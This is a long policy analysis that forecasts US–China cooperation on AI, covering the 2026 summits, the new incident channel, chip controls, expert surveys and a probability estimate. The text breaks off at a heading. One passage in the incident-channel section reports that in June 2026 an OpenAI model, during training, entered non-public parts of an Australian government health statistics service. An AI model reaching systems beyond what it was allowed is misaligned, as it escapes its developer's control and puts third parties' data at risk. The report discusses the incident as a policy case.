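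It is unclear how much confidence allies lost. Capelouto reports that the order badly disrupted foreign companies and governments and strengthened an existing wish for technological independence from the United States. This is a reporter's judgement, and other evidence suggests otherwise. Pax Silica's ten new partners joined on 25 and 26 June, while the models were still unavailable. Either the damage was modest, or these governments needed American technology too much to stay away, or they thought signing committed them to little.

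Germany's National Security Council decided the same month to create an AI security institute. Wählisch links the public debate about the institute to fears that criminals could use Mythos against German banks, so we should not read the decision as a reply to the American order. A new institute would still make Germany less dependent on American assessments. If Germany also joined the Network, it would become the eleventh member, after choosing to stay out in 2024. Additional well-funded institutes would help the Network survive an American exit, much as other laboratories helped the influenza network when the United States left the WHO.

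The September request to withhold models from Britain came less than three months after Anthropic's models returned. Two interruptions in one year suggest that allies should expect more, even if each is short. The interruptions also give allied governments a reason to pay for their own models and testers, which over several years could weaken Washington's ability to speak for them in any agreement with China.

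### Which signs should move a forecast?

The signs differ in how easily a government with no interest in cooperating could produce them.

| Sign | Weight | Reason | What to look for in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on declarations | Very low | Governments can sign without changing anything | A text with deadlines or numbers that the United States and China both sign |
| Names of institutes | Very low | The American centre kept its main duties after its first renaming | A change in legal duties |
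| Attendance at meetings | Low | One official can attend for a whole government | Whether senior technical staff keep coming |
| Budgets | Moderate | Money has other uses, and parliaments have to approve it | An American appropriation well above $10 million |
| Published joint tests | High | They take months of work and expose each side's methods | The United States as a named participant in the next exercise |
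| Early access for foreign testers | High | Companies and their government both give up some secrecy | Another American hold, and how long it lasts |
| Confidential data exchanged | Highest, but rarely visible | A rival could exploit it | Official confirmation that one government acted on another's warning |

The size of an institute's budget is weaker evidence about cooperation than it might seem. Britain's larger budget paid for expertise but could not guarantee access. An increase in the American centre's budget could go mostly to testing Chinese models for weaknesses, which would strengthen the centre without making cooperation more likely. A budget line for joint work would be much better evidence than a larger total.

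Joint tests also vary in value. The institutes began with open-weight models because no company had to agree and no secrets were at risk. The United States and China could start the same way, by testing an American and a Chinese open-weight model for an ordinary failure, such as giving different answers in different languages. A published result would show that their specialists can work together, and might count towards the level 2 question if the models were near the frontier. It would be little evidence about whether either government would let the other examine an unreleased model.

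## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In 2024 their presidents also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have published these commitments. American officials describe two further understandings from the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, but China's official accounts contain neither. No agreement so far restricts what either country's companies may build.

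### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the American team wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese team wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The conversation turned to trade and politics, and the two governments held no second session under President Biden.

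Ryan Hass, who once helped run China policy at the White House, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blames the preparation, because the two sides had not settled an agenda beforehand. These accounts are all American, and a Chinese official might reply that it was reasonable to raise the chip controls because they were the most important AI issue between the two countries.

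In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander say officials negotiated only when and how to announce this position. The statement created no meetings, duties or inspections.

### From the Beijing summit to the first talks under Trump

Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a looser commitment than a protocol.

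The leaders made this agreement despite open hostility over AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the disputes surrounding the visit, including one over a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of American companies' most advanced AI.

Four months passed before the two sides held talks. In early September, sources told Reuters that the governments were preparing a formal meeting on AI alone, the first of Trump's second term, according to 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). The discussion that followed was part of the eighth round of their trade negotiations, where Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng talked about AI in New York, according to Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism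 and promised to pursue follow-up work through the same mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, which makes it easier to keep AI on the agenda. But they are economic officials, so a breakdown in the tariff talks could now stop the AI talks too. The Board of Trade that the leaders set up in May seemed designed to avoid this problem. Liu observed that it appeared to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

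### The September agreement

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published nearly identical sentences establishing a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which is China's list of results, places the AI agreement seventh of eight.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter as much for AI safety as the AI channel, because military officers would be among the first to respond if an AI accident looked like an attack. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability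 more durable than the leaders' personal relationship.

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both names cover the same systems. It could matter if one government later argued that an ordinary AI failure was not a "super intelligence incident" and so did not require a warning.

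### What would trigger an alert?

The September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz noted that they left open how serious an event had to be to count as one and what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements did not cover these points or identify who would staff the line, according to EconoTimes. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

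An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the channel covers only serious harm, the United States would not have had to tell China, but if it covers any case in which a model gets out of its developer's control, a warning might have been due even though the incident did not affect China.

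If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Chinese officials might have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack, so a warning within hours would have been very valuable. Christopher LaRoche fears this kind of mistake, according to his *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. He argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. The company would also have to tell the American government about the accident before the government could warn anyone.

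### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

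Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military AI in another television interview.

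Bessent's words, as quoted by AsiaOne, allow at least two readings. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include a drone choosing its target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An officer could meet this second standard by ordering an attack and leaving every later choice to machines. He did not explain what counts as being involved.

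China's accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer Chinese version by Xinhua reporters, adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. It uses "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks and "AI" for Xi's.

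| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Published in September | Published in September |
| Incident channel | Published in September | Published in September |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | Announced by the White House | Official text uses "AI" |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent | Absent from the public summary |
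| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, on television | Absent from both Xinhua accounts |
| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent, on television | Absent from both Xinhua accounts; Xi spoke of human control in general |

Only American officials have described the Shenzhen understanding, so forecasters cannot treat it as a Chinese commitment. China may have agreed to it without saying so, since official summaries of such meetings are short and a pledge on military AI would fit what Xi said about human control. But the level 3 question requires a pledge that both governments have published in writing, so the understanding does not yet count towards it.

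### Did the November session take place?

No public source confirms that the November session of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date, and neither of Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen summit mentions a separate session. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the promised session.

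A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence about the dialogue's future, since the two sides had already discussed AI in New York. But failing to hold the first scheduled session would be a poor start for talks that need to become routine. If officials met but said nothing publicly, the meeting might not count, because the working version of the level 1 question counts only official dialogues and publicly confirmed uses of the channel.

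### Chip restrictions alongside the talks

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to slow China's progress in military and frontier AI. Trump loosened the rules in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Chinese customers had ordered few, which he attributed to China building its own supply.

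The restrictions of 16 November also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting had let a Chinese company train a model on chips it could not legally import. Bessent said the government had curtailed this remote access.

Mao Ning criticised American policy on the same day, when a reporter asked whether a new agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. She said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She also said that the two sides were still in touch about the summit, which went ahead three days later.

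China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, so its decision to go ahead with the Shenzhen meeting is modest evidence that it can now keep chip disputes separate from talks. However, Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific that week, and cancelling would have embarrassed him. Taiwan would be a harder test, and Xi raised it again in Shenzhen, urging the United States to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

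The chip restrictions hurt the prospects for binding limits more than those for an incident channel. Axelrod's warning against trying to bankrupt a rival applies to these restrictions. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington means to keep them permanently behind, they will probably see a cap on frontier training as part of the same plan. An incident channel avoids this problem because it would not change either country's position in the race.

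### Should the talks aim at exchange, a trade or enforceable limits?

Specialists disagree about what the United States should offer China and what it should ask for in return. MacCarthy and Schonander would have it offer only information. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government explains how it tests models and reduces their risks, but neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. They would start with the risks of cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cripple critical infrastructure.

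They would keep export controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see pressure to close them as an attempt to weaken its companies. Access is just as sensitive in Washington. Anthropic has let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software, but none of them is Chinese. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

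The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to go beyond exchanging methods, and thinks they could build a crisis-management mechanism and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious until the two sides have built some trust. But Triolo's proposal addresses the gap in the incident channel more directly, since officials can't promptly report a dangerous event unless they know which events count as dangerous.

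Under a second proposal, "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should reject this, as it did in 2024. A serious weakness is the order of the exchange, because China could use the chips as soon as they arrived and the United States could not take them back, but it might take years to find out whether China had kept its promises. The Baruch Plan raised a similar difficulty.

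A trade involving chips still has some merit. If the two sides only exchange practices, neither loses much when the other stops taking part, so neither has much reason to keep its commitments. A supply of chips that the United States could cut off would give China a continuing reason to comply. Delivering the chips in small batches, with checks in between, would limit the damage from cheating, but only if the United States could carry out the checks.

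Singer prefers narrow talks on how to test for extreme risks. Governments could compare how they organise red teams, groups of specialists who try to make a model misbehave. They should not share the prompts that draw out sensitive information or the specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. Singer thinks such talks have better prospects now than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now study these risks too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's.

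Chris McGuire wants limits that fall more heavily on China and would tighten export controls at the same time. He argues that tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. They may not prevent talks, but China has little apparent reason to accept a limit that preserves an American lead while the United States works to widen it. Equal limits, such as those proposed by Scher and colleagues, avoid this objection but need far more inspection than either government has offered.

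The September agreement is closest to the modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, and Bessent's November agenda was similar. No public evidence suggests that the governments are negotiating a trade of chips for safety or an enforceable limit. The more ambitious designs are therefore relevant mainly to how likely the two governments are to reach levels 3 and 4, and hardly at all to whether the present channel survives.

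### Seven years of unofficial talks

Former officials and scholars can keep talking when their governments do not. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. It has outlasted two American administrations and the suspensions of official military and nuclear talks.

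R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' discussion that the group rests on shared interests rather than trust. Both sides worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and about an AI accident drawing them into an unwanted war. Participants can explore ideas that an official could not safely raise, because either government can disown the result. They can also study details that officials don't have time for.

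The talks have lasted because they are independent of both governments, which have little reason to cancel meetings that don't bind them. For the same reason, participants cannot promise that either government will act. Hass, another participant, describes progress as "very jagged", with some meetings achieving little and others moving quickly. These are insiders' judgements of their own project. Still, both countries now have people who know the subject and each other, which could make the official dialogue easier to restart after an interruption.

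### Domestic politics in both countries

In Shenzhen, on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them, BigGo Finance reported. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. His position is consistent if the guardrails are few and do not slow American companies, but it almost rules out a limit on frontier training while he is president.

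Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the AI industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible, and supporting them is easier than supporting a slowdown itself.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the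 established companies they are supposed to control.

Most evidence puts the American lead over China at four to nine months, so a single wait of two or three months could use up between about a fifth and three-quarters of it if Chinese developers did not wait too. American companies would have to repeat the wait with each much stronger model. Support for a lasting American rule may therefore depend on whether China adopts a similar one, even without a signed agreement.

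Republican losses in the November midterm elections gave Trump a reason to seek quick results from China. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. Trump can reach an understanding with Xi without Senate approval, but his successor could drop it just as easily in January 2029.

Outsiders can see much less of the argument in China. Edelman finds it significant that people in Beijing now admit the technology is moving too fast for their government to keep up. Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, attended the Shenzhen meeting, as did He Lifeng. Earlier in the year, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Cai might lead China's side of the AI talks. They thought his rank would bring authority but feared the first session would become political, as the one in Geneva had. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun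 said that China was ready to continue the dialogue with Washington and wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

### The December meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their agenda so far is mostly trade. Their tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne expected its future to depend on the Miami meeting, although BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had already agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Because the first AI discussion of Trump's second term took place within the trade talks, a collapse of the truce would also put the AI dialogue at risk.

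The most useful results on AI would be small and specific. A date for the next session would show that the dialogue has its own schedule. A named contact on each side and a short list of reportable incidents would make the announced channel something officials could use. If both governments also published the same sentence on human involvement in military action, forecasters could track a written pledge for the level 3 question.

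## What odds do forecasters and experts give?

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Estimates on more loosely worded questions have been as high as 35 per cent for 2030. Most foreign policy experts in a large survey expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. All these forecasts predate the incident channel agreed in September, and nearly all concern whether governments will reach an agreement, so they are little help in judging how long one would last.

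### How wording changes the odds of a treaty

By October 2025, the odds for 2030 had fallen on the two older Metaculus questions, on whether both countries would sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" and whether both would be party to one. The latest values below, from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, come from a single page, so they are the fairest pair to compare.

| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Forecasters |
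|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | – |
| Both party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Both party to a treaty | By October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |
| Both have signed a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% | – |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Both have signed a treaty | By October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |

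The 9 per cent question is stricter in that it would not count a treaty that only monitored AI development, but it may be looser in that two governments can reach an agreement without a treaty.

The deadlines also differ. If the chance of a deal is the same every year, 9 per cent over the two and a half years from June 2026 to the start of 2029 becomes about 12 per cent by the start of 2030. The extra year accounts for nearly half of the gap between 9 and 16 per cent. Differences in wording, date and crowd must explain the rest.

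Such gaps are hard to interpret when the crowd is small. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the median of 22 people has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 1.6 points for 144 people. The fall from 19 to 16 per cent in the second half of 2025 could easily be noise.

The larger fall, from 35 to 26 per cent for a signed treaty, came as the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26. Seven pessimistic newcomers could have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind, moving it from the tenth-lowest of the original estimates to between the sixth and seventh. But forecasts on both questions fell over the same year and for every date they share, which makes a real loss of confidence more likely.

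In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and AI specialists. Participants gave a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs. The later figure for being party to a treaty is the same, but the match means little because only five or six people answered the average workshop question, and the workshop asked about a narrower kind of treaty.

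### Moratoriums and a new safety organisation

On Manifold, where traders bet play money, a market on an international moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 stood at 23 per cent in March 2026, but it had only a handful of traders. Extending the 9 per cent Metaculus forecast to the same date, assuming a constant yearly chance, gives a similar figure of about 25 per cent, although a moratorium would be much more demanding than many other limits.

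The market's rules may explain part of the high figure. Manifold would count a moratorium adopted by a US-led coalition without China, if its members committed to enforcing it against outsiders and threatened escalation. The 23 per cent therefore covers a scenario in which one rival tries to coerce the other, as well as cooperation between them.

Another Manifold market, on a US-China AI partnership by the end of 2026, stood at 16 per cent in May. It would resolve yes if the United States lifted its controls on top AI chips or if major American and Chinese organisations announced a joint language model. Washington could lift the controls on its own for commercial reasons, without any cooperation on safety. A third Manifold market concerns a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. It requires two of three developments, only one of which is a formal international agreement, so it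 could resolve yes through voluntary pauses by companies and domestic regulation alone.

The odds are higher for a new body that allies could create among themselves. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stood at 35 per cent in July 2026, with 86 forecasters. To count, the organisation needs at least three G7 members, so Britain, France and Canada could found it without either leading AI power. The reasons listed beside the forecast are a poor guide to how people reached it, because American opposition to safety agreements is listed as lowering the chance and American opposition to international oversight as raising it.

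### What did the foreign policy experts expect?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed people who know foreign policy better than most users of forecasting sites. It emailed its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes abroad. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, and 41 per cent were 65 or older. The results are therefore much better evidence of American expectations than of Chinese ones.

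Respondents placed AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fully fragmented to fully coherent, where full coherence meant that all major countries followed common rules with enforcement. More than 80 per cent chose a point below the middle, and the median score was 29 out of 100. The score measures how much order respondents expected, not the probability of a global agreement. Someone certain that a few weak common rules would exist could have answered 29.

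Respondents most often named a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one. The survey gave no probability for such an agreement, so this does not mean respondents expected one. Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect" in a separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, but that is their own judgement.

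More than 70 per cent of respondents thought that a serious AI accident, or a binding treaty, would make governance more coherent if it happened, and only 9 per cent thought an accident would have minimal effect. The summary also overstates this result, saying that more than 70 per cent see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. Respondents could expect an accident to have this effect and still think one unlikely.

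### How likely is the accident that might force a deal?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel that helps with this question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event did occur, the experts put the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031. The same calculation for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gives about 18 per cent. (Multiplying medians is only an approximation.)

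The 2023 workshop gave an 80 per cent chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030. It counted any disaster that led even one head of state or senior minister from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The two figures are compatible because a frightening but fairly harmless incident would meet the workshop's definition but not the panel's. Anyone who expects an accident to bring the United States and China together therefore has to decide how bad the accident would need to be.

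Workshop participants estimated a 30 per cent chance that the United States would limit computing power by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened first, and a 10 per cent chance if it did not. These estimates concern domestic policy. Agreement with a rival would be harder to reach, and an accident could make it even harder if each government blamed the other.

The panel also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order of 12 June against two Anthropic models came days after the survey closed, but it did not count because the company had already released them. The forecast therefore does not measure the chance of forceful government action in general.

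### Did the 2026 summits change the odds?

The Metaculus figures, the CFR survey and the panel's forecasts all date from before the September summit, so none reflects it or the Shenzhen meeting. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports more recent odds, from October, but they concern a pause that Anthropic could have made without any government's agreement.

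Analysts writing just before the September summit mostly gave no numerical odds. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warned in its headline against counting the two leaders out.

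The summit then produced a safety channel but no slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Campbell's forecast fits this result best. But "little agreement" could also describe it, along with almost any other outcome short of a treaty, and this vagueness makes verbal forecasts hard to score.

The two summits produced an incident channel and matching statements, but no treaty or limits on AI development, so they settled none of the treaty or moratorium questions. The channel is some evidence that the two governments can negotiate about AI, which should raise the 9 per cent slightly. Trump's rejection of "strong regulations" in Shenzhen should lower it. Both changes are small, so the June figure remains a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of an agreement on limits.

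The summits matter more for questions that depend on what counts as an "agreement". After Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that the two powers had "agreed" on it. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the declaration did not amount to a formal agreement. The rules in Polymarket's *US x China tariff agreement by June 30* exclude informal announcements but also accept an overwhelming consensus of credible reporting that the governments have reached an agreement. Under similar rules for AI, the Lima statement could have started a long dispute over the payout.

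### How accurate are forecasts like these?

Groups of forecasters have a good record on short-range geopolitical questions. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reports that crowds have repeatedly beaten single experts. The best-known example, the Good Judgment Project, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. fp21's evidence review, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, finds that new methods have outperformed even highly trained intelligence analysts, but calls much of the research immature.

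Most of that tournament's questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. A forecast for the end of 2031 is at the top of that range.

Success at forecasting that a trend will continue is weak evidence of skill at predicting a treaty on frontier AI, which would break with the past. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a crowd to judge which of several futures was most likely. It reported that the top two both involved rising tension between the United States and China. Tension did rise, but anyone who expected recent trends to continue would have predicted the same.

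Some confident long-range forecasts about China and the United States have failed. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg Economics expected China's economy to overtake America's by the early 2030s, but in 2023 it moved the date to the mid-2040s. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin give this example in *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 447 strategists. In the survey, 58 per cent still expected China to be the top economic power within ten years. Lipsky and Yin think this majority is very likely wrong.

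Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that later occurred, and specialists gave 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These averages make cautious forecasters look worse than they were, because they leave out the advances those forecasters rightly doubted. Still, if AI keeps surprising people, political estimates that assume slower progress may be wrong too. Faster progress could frighten governments into an agreement or persuade them that one is too dangerous, so it is unclear whether to raise or lower the 9 per cent estimate.

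The record of forecasts on AI treaties is almost useless for testing forecasters' accuracy. On Metaculus, the crowd scored 98 out of 100 for predicting that the two countries would not be party to one by the start of 2025. In another Metaculus question, 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1 per cent chance, and no treaty followed. A 5 per cent forecast would have looked almost as accurate. Showing which forecast was better would take dozens of such questions, and there are only a few.

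Real-money markets have these problems too. Orrery's *US x China tariff agreement by July 31* shows a real-money market on a trade deal falling by 38.5 points in a week, to 9 per cent. News may explain some of the fall, but with only $22,700 in visible orders, one modest bet could move the price. Careless reporting can also make experts' forecasts misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of a question about AI progress after publishing *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had asked panellists to predict which scenario other panellists would later choose, and a reader pointed out that the answers were not simply the probabilities of the scenarios.

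### Why the numbers say little about survival

Almost every question covers only whether an agreement is reached, not whether it lasts. For example, Polymarket's *US x China tariff agreement by May 31* pays out "regardless of if/when the agreement goes into effect", so a deal that collapsed a week later would still count.

The Metaculus question about being party to a treaty comes closest to measuring survival, since a country that signed and then left would no longer count. On the latest figures, the chance that both countries would be parties if both had signed is 62 per cent for 2030 and 63 per cent for 2035, up from 57 and 52 per cent on the older figures. Much of the gap from 100 per cent is probably due to treaties that never take effect, so these percentages are low estimates of how often a treaty would last once in force. They are also noisy, because each is a ratio of two forecasts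 from small crowds.

Gruetzemacher (2024) describes role-playing games in which players act out a race to build advanced AI. International agreements emerged repeatedly, and so did challenges to their robustness. Players risk nothing by breaking a promise, so the games can't be used to estimate the rate at which real agreements fail, but they suggest that forecasters should not assume a signed agreement will last.

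A Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force might end an agreement, because it would threaten every level of cooperation at once. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 70 per cent of respondents expected such an attempt within ten years, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. That figure is a share of people, not a probability, and every respondent could have agreed with the statement while putting the chance at only 55 per cent. In CFR's survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance.

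On domestic rules, the 2023 workshop gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting that October, within months of the workshop. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The forecasters had underestimated how soon the rule would be adopted, and their question did not cover how long it would last.

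## How can the evidence be combined into an estimate?

Multiplying three probabilities gives a rough forecast for each level of cooperation. With the inputs used here, the US–China incident channel has about a 58 per cent chance of still working five years after the governments agreed to set it up. The two governments have about a 3 per cent chance of agreeing on a binding limit on frontier AI before 2029 and still obeying it five years later. Both figures are illustrative, and other reasonable inputs would put the second anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent.

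### A binding limit, worked through

The calculation extends the earlier formula for an agreement that exists and lasts:

P(lasting cooperation) = P(reached by a date) × P(still in force after five years, if reached) × P(obeyed, if in force).

The date is 31 December 2028 because the most relevant forecast uses it. "Obeyed" means that both governments are doing what the agreement requires five years after it is reached. An agreement reached in 2028 would not get to that point until 2033, so the results do not directly answer the four questions that resolve at the end of 2031.

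**Reached.** Metaculus forecasters gave a 9 per cent chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029. That may be too high for level 4, since their question could count a limit without inspection. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the team behind the superhuman AI scenario *AI 2027* has since proposed a verified agreement led by the United States and China, and gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. The low value is 5 per cent. The high value is 16 per cent, the Metaculus figure for the looser question of whether both countries will be party to a treaty by 2030.

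The estimated chance that a signed limit takes effect and stays in force for five years is 52 to 91 per cent. Six of the eight nuclear treaties that the superpowers signed, or 75 per cent, took effect. At the hazard rate since 2019, 69 per cent of agreements in force would survive five years. Multiplying these two percentages gives the low value. The high value assumes that the limit takes effect at once and counts only withdrawals from the six treaties as failures.

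None of the six nuclear treaties broke down in its first five years. Six successes out of six do not prove that a seventh treaty will succeed, so Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives 7/8, or 88 per cent, as the high value for the chance that governments obey a limit on AI for five years. If verification fails, the limit is no better than an uninspected pledge. Governments broke the two closest precedents for such a pledge, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 2015 cyber accord, within five years, so the same rule gives 1/4, or 25 per cent.

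Multiplying the low values gives 0.05 × 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.0065, or 0.65 per cent, and multiplying the high values gives 0.16 × 0.91 × 0.88 = 0.128, or about 13 per cent. Because the inputs are multiplied, a sensible middle value is the square root of the product of these two results, about 3 per cent.

### The other three levels

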